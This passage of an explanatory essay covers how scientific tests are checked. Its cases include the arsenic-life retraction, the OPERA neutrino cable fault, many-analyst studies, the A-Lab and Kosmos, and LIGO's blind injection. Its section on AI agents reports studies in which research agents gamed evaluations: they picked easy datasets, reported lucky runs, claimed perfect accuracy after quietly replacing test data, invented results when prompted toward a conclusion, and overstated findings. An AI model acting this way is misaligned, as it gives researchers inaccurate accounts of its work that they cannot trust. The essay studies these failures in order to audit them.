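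*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. Holden Thorp, its editor-in-chief, wrote that there had been no deliberate fraud, but that the journal now also retracts papers whose experiments don't support their key conclusions. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, gave contamination as the reason in a blog post, though not in the retraction notice.

Most of the authors signed a letter defending the data. One of them, Ariel Anbar of Arizona State University, told Retraction Watch that critics had raised contamination in 2011 and that the authors had "soundly dealt with" it then. He also said that the failed replications differed materially from the original experiment, and that a dispute over interpretation does not justify a retraction.

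Anbar has a point about the growth experiment, since Reaves and colleagues had to change the growth medium. His objection is weaker against the DNA result, because they used the same strain, matched the levels of arsenate and phosphate, and found similar amounts of arsenate before washing it off. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* in 2010, asks why the original team never ran the obvious follow-up experiments in the years since.

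The few qualified readers who peer-reviewed the paper did not catch the confound. Catching it took people who knew how arsenate behaves in water and how strongly salts stick to DNA. After they raised the problem, rinsing the DNA with distilled water settled the question.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN, some 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. They had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos, and the random error was only about 7 nanoseconds. Randomization did not apply because the team was comparing a measured travel time with a calculated one.

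*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how carefully the team measured distance and time. A survey fixed the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond, and Switzerland's national metrology institute had calibrated the timing equipment. One remaining worry was that CERN sent its protons in long pulses, so nobody knew which moment of a pulse had produced a given neutrino. That autumn CERN sent very short bunches instead, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause, but the new test relied on the same clock.

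The team found the fault during the winter shutdown, when it remeasured how long the GPS receiver's time signal took to reach the detector's master clock. The delay was about 73 nanoseconds longer than in the earlier calibration because a fibre-optic cable was slightly loose. The clock also ran at slightly the wrong rate, which partly hid the cable's effect. The team announced both problems in February 2012.

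A second check confirmed the cable fault and dated it. Another detector, LVD, stands about 160 metres from OPERA in the same underground laboratory, and a few particles from cosmic rays cross both. Their flight time between the detectors doesn't change, so the gap between the two clocks should have stayed constant. In the combined records it shifted by about 73 nanoseconds between August 2008 and December 2011. With the corrections, Adam and colleagues put the neutrinos 6.5 nanoseconds ahead of light, with a random error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with light speed.

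The late clock affected only one side of the comparison, the measured time, so its error did not cancel out and looked exactly like fast neutrinos. Recording ten times as many neutrinos would have reduced the random error but not the error from the clock.

Physicists kept looking for a fault because the result was so hard to believe. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed it by about 25 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had far less energy, so the two results didn't strictly contradict each other, but few physicists expected energy to make that much difference. If the loose cable had produced a result that everyone expected, physicists might not have found it.

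### Comparisons that AI agents design

AI agents now design comparisons too, mostly in machine learning, where the whole experiment is a program. There are no lab materials or equipment to confound the results, but a new method can still score higher just because the agent picked an easier dataset, or because it tried twenty versions and reported only the one that scored highest by chance.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They asked each system to do research on a puzzle about strings of coloured shapes, which they had invented so that the task could not have appeared in either system's training data.

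In one experiment, each system had to choose four test datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it saw only the datasets' names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18 to 47 percent.

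In another experiment, the researchers secretly flipped a fifth or more of the answers in the test data at random, which capped the expected accuracy of any legitimate method. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy in three of its 20 runs, where the cap was 70 or 80 percent. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

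The most telling experiment tested how the systems choose among finished attempts at a project. Luo and colleagues took five attempts and swapped only their test scores, so that the attempt with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that attempt before the swap and picked it 49 percent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent. A system that chooses among many attempts this way will tend to report a lucky one, and a reader who sees only that attempt will credit the method. Developers could fix much of this by hiding the test scores until the end.

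Luo and colleagues then asked whether a reviewer could catch such faults. For each of four kinds of fault (poor choice of datasets, leaks from the test data, misuse of metrics, and selection after the fact), they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. Where the systems hadn't produced enough faulty projects, as with data leaks, the researchers added the faults by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper plus the system's logs and code.

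| | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects it caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects it wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

From the paper alone, the model did no better than chance. With the logs and code it did much better, but its false alarm rate of 30 percent was high. If only one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would have the fault. The study used one small model from 2025, and a current one would probably read the logs better. But even a stronger model can't do much with the paper alone if the paper never mentions the nineteen failed attempts.

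An agent can also lose track of what it set out to measure. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked an earlier version of The AI Scientist for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. One of its experiments reported better accuracy but used more computing power. That version ran on a 2024 model, and five of its twelve experiments crashed, so the study is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

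In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that do research, mainly in machine learning. They describe an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a setting at once, then credits its own idea with the improvement. They write that agents usually check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely that only the factor under test differed. They find independent audits for confounds in agent-designed comparisons "close to absent", though this is their impression from reading the literature and is not based on a count.

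Of the 24 systems surveyed, 83 percent came with code and 71 percent with prompts, but only 38 percent with the random seeds or logs a reviewer would need to retrace a run. Nobody checked whether the released code still runs. For two thirds of the systems, developers disclosed how the system selected its results. One person did the main classification, and a second reclassified ten of the systems from their abstracts. The two agreed 90 percent of the time on what developers had released, but only 60 percent of the time on whether they had disclosed the selection method. The figures for code and logs are therefore fairly reliable, but the selection figure is rough.

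Ding and colleagues argue that the best audit is to run the experiment again with a single change. They cite work on finding the step that caused an agent's failure, where replaying the run with one step changed was far more reliable than asking a language model to read the record. In machine learning, this could take little effort. If an agent changed the method, the dataset and a setting together, a second agent with little expertise could undo the changes one at a time to see which of them affected the score. But it could undo only the changes that appear in the code. In the arsenic experiment, for example, a log wouldn't have listed phosphate as an ingredient if the team didn't know it was there.

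## Reading ambiguous results

Even a comparison free of confounds produces only raw data, such as images of liver tissue or a file of survey answers. To reach a verdict, someone has to decide which data to leave out, what to calculate from the rest, which statistical model to use, and how strong a result must be to count as evidence.

Suppose the liver team measures collagen in six untreated dishes and six dishes treated with a drug. The invented readings are 96, 98, 100, 100, 102 and 104 for the untreated dishes, and 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 and 110 for the treated ones. Welch's t-test, a standard test, gives a p-value of about 0.17 for all twelve dishes. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Without the dish that measured 110, the p-value drops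 below 0.001.

So the verdict depends on whether that one dish belongs in the analysis. If it was contaminated, the team should drop it. If its cells are of a kind that the drug doesn't help, dropping it would hide an important limit of the drug. The team can't tell which is true from the twelve numbers alone, but someone who looks at the dish under a microscope might be able to.

The team also has to choose whether to score whole dishes or single cells, whether to compare raw values or logarithms, and whether to adjust for the day each batch was grown. Five such choices with three defensible options each allow 243 different analyses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". A researcher can choose one analysis in good faith and never notice the alternatives.

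### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers can measure how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not (recounted in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*).

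Part of the trouble was that the question was ambiguous. Sociologists who reanalysed the study found four interpretations of the question, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study of the same kind. For instance, a team has to consider how roughly each player plays if it wants to know whether referees are biased, but not if it only wants to know who gets more cards.

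Analysts who otherwise agree can also reach different conclusions because they set different thresholds for a signal. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was significantly active. No two teams chose identical workflows, and their answers varied considerably, even among teams whose maps of brain activity were very similar at an earlier stage of the analysis. Teams with similar maps can give opposite answers when the activity falls just above one team's cutoff and just below another's.

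The most thorough attempt to explain such disagreements comes from social science. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used international survey data from 31 countries and produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

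Breznau and colleagues then tried to predict the results from 107 features of the analyses and the teams. Research design choices explained 2.6 percent of the variance in the numerical results. The researchers' characteristics, including their expertise and prior beliefs, explained at most 1.2 percent. About 95 percent of the variance remained unexplained.

Ecologists have found similar disagreement. In *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), 174 teams analysed data on blue tits or *Eucalyptus* trees, and some found effects in the opposite direction to the average. Analyses far from the average were no more likely to receive poor peer reviews than analyses close to it.

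### Whether experts are good judges

These studies seriously challenge the idea that testing needs experts. If trained researchers disagree this much, and their expertise barely predicts their findings, a laboratory might lose little by giving the data to an AI system or to anyone who can run statistical software.

But the disagreement comes partly from turning numerical estimates into verdicts. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out that 90 percent of the standardized estimates in the immigration study were between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the teams found an effect close to zero. They disagreed about whether it was distinguishable from zero, which matters less to someone deciding on a policy.

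The 95 percent figure is also easy to misread. The teams started from the same data, so their own choices must have produced the differences. Most of the variance is unexplained because the list of choices and the model that combined them didn't capture what mattered. The calculation had to omit 59 choices that only one or two teams made. Many teams also submitted a dozen or more models each. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, which compares such studies, excluded this one because it was unclear which estimate should represent each team.

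The finding about expertise is weaker than it sounds, because nearly everyone in the study had some. Of the researchers, 83 percent had taught data analysis and 70 percent had published on the topic or a relevant method. Comparing them with each other reveals little about how they would compare with beginners. Other studies do find a connection between expertise and results. In a reanalysis of the football study, teams that inspired more confidence in their peers got more similar results. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports a link between experience and reproducibility in another kind of brain imaging.

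Prior beliefs may also matter more than the first analysis suggested. Breznau and the economist George Borjas later reanalysed the immigration data and found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams who opposed it. This suggests that some of the experts' disagreement came from bias.

The objection is therefore right about borderline results. One expert's verdict on a small effect in survey data deserves little weight by itself. But the analysts in these studies had to answer from a fixed dataset, whereas a liver biologist who is unsure about a result can grow more tissue and repeat the test.

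### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can repeat these studies cheaply. A finance study with 164 human teams took about 27 person-years of work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar study with 150 agents based on Anthropic's Claude models, which took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the US stock market.

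The agents also disagreed about whether trading volume had gone up or down. Those that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent a year. Both answers are reasonable, because the fund's price rose over the decade. The middle half of all the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned a quarter of a point or less. A person could therefore resolve most of the disagreement by saying which measure they cared about. Disagreements about some of the other hypotheses were harder to resolve. For one measure of trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14 percent of the variance.

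The agents' choices depended on their underlying model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one family of statistics, while every agent running on Claude Opus used another. A laboratory that used only Opus would have seen complete agreement about the measure and might have mistaken a tendency of the model for evidence. All 150 agents also fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the relative-change method that 58 percent of the human teams had chosen, but the instructions may have steered the agents towards a trend.

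Letting the agents review each other's work hardly reduced the spread. After reading the reviews, 42 percent of the agents changed their measure, but not in any consistent direction. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports. The estimates converged sharply within some groups, but apparently because the agents imitated the reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been toward that measure.

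A user can also steer an agent towards a conclusion. Bertran and colleagues used agents built on four models from 2025 to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football one. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The researchers varied the agents' instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset.

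The auditor rejected 57 percent of the analyses by agents with the most aggressive instructions and 23 percent of those by agents with neutral ones. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap between the two groups' results but didn't close it. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect, so ordinary enthusiasm in a prompt may do little harm, but repeated requests for a better result are more worrying.

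Results can vary even without steering. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models wrote different analyses when rerun with identical settings, though it tested only one task and did not let the models revise their code. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they may still make different choices about whether to count dollars or shares, since neither choice is a mistake.

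### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

With preregistration, researchers file their analysis plan before they see the results. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report the most pleasing one. The liver team, for example, would have to state in advance that it will exclude a dish only if it shows signs of contamination.

Preregistration doesn't make different teams choose the same plan. The teams in the immigration study submitted their plans before running their models, and their results still diverged. AI agents may also make cheating easier. If the data already exist, someone can have an agent try a hundred analyses in an afternoon and then preregister the one that gave the result they wanted. Bertran and colleagues propose that researchers disclose their prompts along with their code and data. That would help, but a reader would also need a complete record of the discarded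 runs.

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher instead runs every defensible combination of choices and reports the whole range of results. In the twelve-dish example, the report would include the analyses with and without the odd dish, so readers could see how much the result depends on it.

Somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that the method assumes every included analysis to be correct. A solid result can look fragile if bad analyses are included, and leaving out good ones can hide a result's fragility. The share of analyses that agree with a claim also isn't the probability that the claim is true, because three nearly identical analyses count three times.

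Gao and Xiao have automated much of the procedure. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, a second rates whether each is valid, a third runs the combinations and a fourth checks the code. They applied this system to ten papers from a management journal at a median cost of $56 per paper. In six of the ten, at least 93 percent of the analyses found an effect in the same direction as the main published one. But the effect was both statistically significant and in the published direction in more than half of the analyses for only two papers, and in none of the analyses for two others.

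The sample was small and only partly random, and these figures depend on what the second agent accepted as valid. In three papers, it rated the study's main choice as invalid. It may have been right, but only someone who knows the statistics can tell. Gao and Xiao caution against treating the output as an automated verdict. The system can still save an expert a lot of time by showing which two or three choices the result depends on.

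A list of analysis choices can also miss the important one, just as a list of hypotheses can miss an explanation. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI analyses fell outside the fixed list researchers had used to classify them. In one example, an unlisted choice shifted the conclusion.

*Multiverse simulation to explore the impact of analytical choices* suggests that a research field should agree on the choices that best detect effects already known to exist. That would give analysts a reason to prefer some choices over others, at least in fields that have such effects to test them on.

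### Noticing that a result makes no sense

Choosing among defensible analyses is a different skill from noticing that a result must be wrong. The many-analyst studies above measured only the first skill, since none of them planted an error in the data to see who would spot it. Physicists doubted the OPERA neutrino result because it clashed with what they knew about supernovae and relativity, and no choice of statistical model would have revealed the loose cable. Expertise could therefore matter a great deal for noticing a problem even if it matters little for choosing a model.

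One example is the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory whose 2023 claim of 41 new compounds was criticized. Its team started with 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that researchers can use to identify it. There was no measured pattern for a compound that nobody had made, so the team simulated one from the predicted structure.

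Machine-learning software used these patterns to estimate which compounds each powder contained. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, a standard procedure that adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern best fits the measured one. The team counted an attempt as successful if the target made up more than half of the product. No person had to look at a pattern before the laboratory started its next attempt.

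Palgrave and Schoop published their reanalysis with Joshua Leeman and others in *PRX Energy* in 2024. They found that some of the fits were too poor to support the structures the software had reported. They also found that the predicted structures gave each element its own positions in the crystal, although in real materials similar metals often share positions at random. An ordered arrangement usually produces extra peaks that a disordered one lacks. Where those peaks were missing, the A-Lab had probably made a disordered compound, often one that chemists already knew. This was a main reason they counted none of the 41 as new. They also concluded that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable.

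Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, acknowledged that a person could do a better refinement but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. He has a point, since the robots planned and carried out syntheses with little help, and a disordered product can still contain the intended elements in the intended proportions. But the paper, which *Nature* later corrected, also claimed that the materials were new, and that claim depended on reading the patterns correctly.

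The software looked for the predicted structure and found something that resembled it. A chemist who knows that two metals readily swap places would have asked whether the product was disordered before believing it was new. Asking that question is quick, but a specialist needs much longer to check 41 patterns properly.

Kosmos, an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific, shows a similar gap between calculation and interpretation. Given a dataset and a research goal, it analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They marked 79.4 percent of the statements as supported.

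| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpreting the two together) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only nineteen statements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the synthesis score runs from roughly 36 to 77 percent. The system's developers ran the evaluation, but they had no reason to understate the score. Mitchener and colleagues think the low score probably reflects Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They add that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims, and that finding the valuable discoveries in its reports takes experts in the field a lot of time.

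In one run, Kosmos analyzed data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. It correctly found that levels of the building blocks of DNA and RNA had changed, and its estimates closely matched the original team's unpublished analysis. It then concluded that the brain was recycling these molecules instead of making them from scratch. The data could not support this conclusion because they recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and nobody can reliably infer from that how fast a cell is making it.

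In another run, Kosmos investigated how a DNA variant might protect against type 2 diabetes. It tested whether five nearby genes are controlled by any of 12 proteins whose binding the variant was predicted to disrupt. One protein, ATF3, had a p-value of 0.042 in one database, based on two of the five genes, and 0.31 in another. Kosmos then described increased ATF3 binding as part of a plausible protective pathway. Even if none of the 12 proteins controlled the genes, 12 independent tests would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Unless the 0.042 was already corrected for the number of tests, it is weak evidence. Mitchener and colleagues found independent evidence linking one of the genes to diabetes, so part of the pathway may be real, but that evidence doesn't concern ATF3.

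The research institute Ai2 reports the same difficulty with its own system, AutoDiscovery, which it used with cancer researchers at the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute. According to Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), the system could find hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. It became much more useful once the researchers added their knowledge. Ai2 doesn't report how many hypotheses had this problem.

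Suppose a dataset shows that patients who received more rounds of a treatment lived longer. A system that looks for strong patterns may rank the correlation highly, but an oncologist will see that patients have to stay alive to receive another round, so the correlation could appear even if the treatment had no effect.

AI agents have similar trouble when they must judge their own intermediate results. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on seven stages of an analysis of fly behaviour. The agents solved several stages reliably but struggled most when they had no stated criterion for success. None passed the stage that required tracking several flies through a video without labelled answers. The agents sometimes plotted their results and looked at the plots, as a scientist would, but mostly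 failed to interpret what they saw or act on it. The models dated from early 2026, and newer ones may interpret their results better.

AI systems sometimes find mistakes that people have missed. Ai2 recounts a case from Abraham Flaxman, who edits for the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*. A researcher had an AI system check the algorithms in his published papers, and it pointed to a mistake in one of them. He had to work through the criticism himself before he could tell that it was correct, and he then asked the journal to retract the paper.

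## Checking a test when nobody knows the right answer

Physicists distrusted the OPERA result because they already had a good idea of how fast neutrinos travel. Scientists often check an instrument this way, by seeing whether it gives an answer they know to be right. But when an experiment is the first to look for something, nobody knows what a working instrument should show.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Suppose physicists want to know whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. The regress goes like this:

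1. To find out, they have to build a good detector and see what it records.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if detectable waves reach the Earth, and no signal if they don't.
4. Whether such waves reach the Earth is what the physicists wanted to find out, so they are back at step 1.

Repeating the experiment doesn't obviously help. If a second laboratory gets a different result, somebody has to judge which laboratory did the experiment properly, and the regress starts again. Collins also studied laboratories copying a new type of laser. Those laboratories didn't have this problem, because anyone could see whether the laser worked.

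### Weber's gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space and time. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events, such as collisions between stars, produce them. In 1960 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, began trying to detect them with aluminium cylinders weighing more than a ton. A passing wave should make the cylinders ring. According to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017), his sensors had to pick up changes in length of about $10^{-16}$ metres, roughly a tenth of the width of a proton.

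Noise also shakes the bars, so Weber looked for moments when two distant bars jumped at the same time. In 1969 he reported such coincidences between bars in Maryland and at a laboratory about 1,000 kilometres away. They were about a thousand times more frequent than physicists expected from general relativity. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) explains that waves this strong would have rapidly used up the mass whose gravity holds our galaxy together.

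That was a reason to be suspicious, but the theorists could have been wrong. According to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010), about ten groups tried to repeat Weber's results and none succeeded. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes some of these attempts. Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories built a more sensitive detector and saw nothing in three months. James Levine and Richard Garwin at IBM found no waves either, and Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow found that short pulses were too rare to account for Weber's signals.

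Most of these detectors differed from Weber's, so he could argue that they were worse. His critics also preferred a linear algorithm for picking pulses out of the noise, while he preferred a nonlinear one. He admitted that the linear algorithm was better at finding the short pulses most physicists expected, but concluded that the real pulses must be longer. He also suggested that his bars might store energy that a passing wave could release, which would make them more sensitive than anyone had calculated.

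In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the philosopher of physics Allan Franklin (2010) recounts how the critics tested these ideas. They ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. Drever searched for longer pulses without success. To test the idea about stored energy, his group spent two months feeding its detector pulses too weak to register, and none became detectable. The group then sent in trains of five equal, stronger pulses. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have used up some of it and looked larger than the last, but the group saw no significant difference.

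The critics also found serious problems in Weber's own analysis. A programming error had created false coincidences, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Some critics suspected that he adjusted the threshold for counting a pulse until he got the largest effect. Garwin and Levine showed in a computer simulation that doing so could produce a signal from noise alone.

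By 1975 almost everyone in the field had concluded that Weber had not detected gravitational waves. Weber disagreed until he died in 2000. In 1976 his group published evidence that its coincidences exceeded chance across a range of thresholds, but nobody published a reply. Collins thinks this paper and another from 1977 had no effect.

### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

Collins argues that no formal criterion could decide whose detector was working. He thinks physicists broke the regress by negotiation, and that their careers, other commitments and the prospects for future work influenced the outcome. Franklin thinks they made a reasoned judgment. He accepts that they had no rule for how many failed replications or programming errors it takes to discredit a result, but thinks they had good ways to tell whether a detector was working without first deciding whether gravitational waves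 exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out his strategies. One is calibration, which means checking an instrument on cases where the answer is already known. A physicist with a new spectrometer can first measure hydrogen, whose spectral lines are well established. If the lines appear in the right places, the physicist has good reason to trust the instrument on an unknown substance.

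Scientists can also use independent instruments. Biologists see the same pattern of small dense bodies in cells through ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. These microscopes work differently and have different faults, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

Another strategy is to look for side effects that should appear if the instrument is working. A chemist who dissolves a sample in oil should see the oil's spectrum on top of the sample's. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell should see the cell change shape.

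Experimenters can also rule out known sources of error one by one. When scientists reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings, they argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and the planet's surroundings could not explain the signals.

Franklin adds several strategies, such as using statistics, relying on well-tested theories and checking whether the results make sense together. Galileo's early telescope might have created false spots of light near Jupiter, for example, but it would hardly have created spots that went into eclipse and obeyed Kepler's law of planetary motion. Franklin acknowledges that scientists have used these strategies and still been wrong.

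Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs and checked each other's results. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them with a linear algorithm. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses with his nonlinear algorithm. Franklin thinks this made the critics' results far more credible.

Collins answers that calibration need not have ended the regress, because someone could still argue about whether the test pulse, an electrical push on a metal bar, resembles a gravitational wave, which is a ripple in space. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept this kind of calibration. Weber could also have rejected tests that used the gravity of a nearby moving mass, since that pull isn't a gravitational wave either. Collins denies that he ever called the critics irrational or said that replication is impossible.

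Collins is right that calibration depends on an assumption, as Duhem said of every test, but the assumption is more doubtful in some cases than in others. A detector that misses a pulse of known energy probably misses other pulses of that size. If Weber had said that a gravitational wave acts differently on the bar, his critics could have asked what the difference was and tested for it, as Drever did with the idea about stored energy. Weber could have kept inventing differences, but each one would have had to explain both why he saw waves and why nobody else did.

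Franklin therefore seems right about how the dispute ended, but his case is weaker on whether scientists always apply these strategies impartially. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas once measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. They had judged their apparatus by whether it gave the expected answer, which is what Collins warns about. Other laboratories corrected the error, eventually agreeing on a different value, but only because the measurement mattered enough for many people to repeat it.

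### A secret false signal

Gravitational-wave physicists later made calibration much more demanding. LIGO, which has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors kilometres apart. It works with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. During the 2009–2010 observations, a few members of the two collaborations had permission to secretly add false signals, a test physicists call a blind injection. The analysts knew that this might happen, but not when or how often.

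On 16 September 2010, scientists on duty saw a strong signal that rose in pitch, as expected when two dense stars or black holes spiral together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the Big Dog and asked astronomers to look for an afterglow. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* describes the analysts working as hard as they ever had while worrying that the injection team might be laughing at them.

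Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how the analysts tested whether noise could have produced the signal. They shifted the recording from one LIGO detector by multiples of five seconds and compared it with the other. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second, so any match in the shifted recordings had to be an accident. With enough different shifts, four months of data gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of accidental matches. Five of them were at least as strong as the Big Dog. The analysts multiplied that rate by six, because they had searched six categories of signal:

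$$\frac{5}{200{,}000\ \text{years}}\times6\approx\frac{1}{7{,}000\ \text{years}}$$

All five matches paired the Big Dog signal in the Washington detector with noise in the Louisiana one. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around the event, no accidental match was as strong. To choose between the false-alarm rates with and without those seconds, they needed to know whether the event was noise, which the rates were meant to help them decide. This was another case of the experimenter's regress. They avoided it by reporting the higher rate, which was still low enough to make noise a very unlikely explanation.

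The analysts also checked instruments that record ground movement, sound, magnetic fields, weather and cosmic rays. The Louisiana detector produced a loud burst of noise nine seconds before the stars appeared to merge. They recognised it as a type of glitch that occurred 10 to 30 times a day. The signal lasted less than four seconds in the detector's sensitive range, so the glitch did not overlap it, and the signal remained when the analysts removed the glitch.

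The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened an envelope and learned that the injection team had faked the signal by moving the mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave.

The analysts had wrongly concluded that the signal came from two black holes, when the injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the mistakes were in the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and reversed the signal's sign in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right values.

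This is a small example of Collins's problem. The test signal differed from the wave it was supposed to imitate, and nobody noticed until the envelope was open. But the analysts found the signal despite the errors, so the exercise showed that they could recognise a strong signal of roughly the expected kind and rule out many other causes.

The exercise could not show that a gravitational wave would move the mirrors, because the injection team moved them itself. It also relied on the same general theory of what waves look like that the analysts used in their search. One strong signal reveals little about how often the analysts would miss weak ones, which Abadie and colleagues assessed using large numbers of simulated signals. The exercise also didn't test whether the analysts would reject a convincing false alarm from some unknown fault. They voted to announce a discovery when no wave had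 arrived. That was the correct response to this test, but it shows that they couldn't tell a wave from something else that moved the mirrors in the same way.

An earlier exercise tested a different judgment. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the collaborations report that a data-quality check rejected one of two injected signals because the ground in Louisiana was shaking. They add that they would probably have pursued the signal anyway and dismissed the shaking as its cause. People who understood the detector could see why the check was wrong to reject this signal.

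In September 2015, the upgraded LIGO detectors recorded a real gravitational wave. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015) shows that an online search for bursts flagged it first. That search looks for short signals that appear in both detectors and doesn't assume a detailed model of their source, so the discovery depended less on physicists having guessed the signal's shape correctly in advance.

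### Rivals who agree on the test

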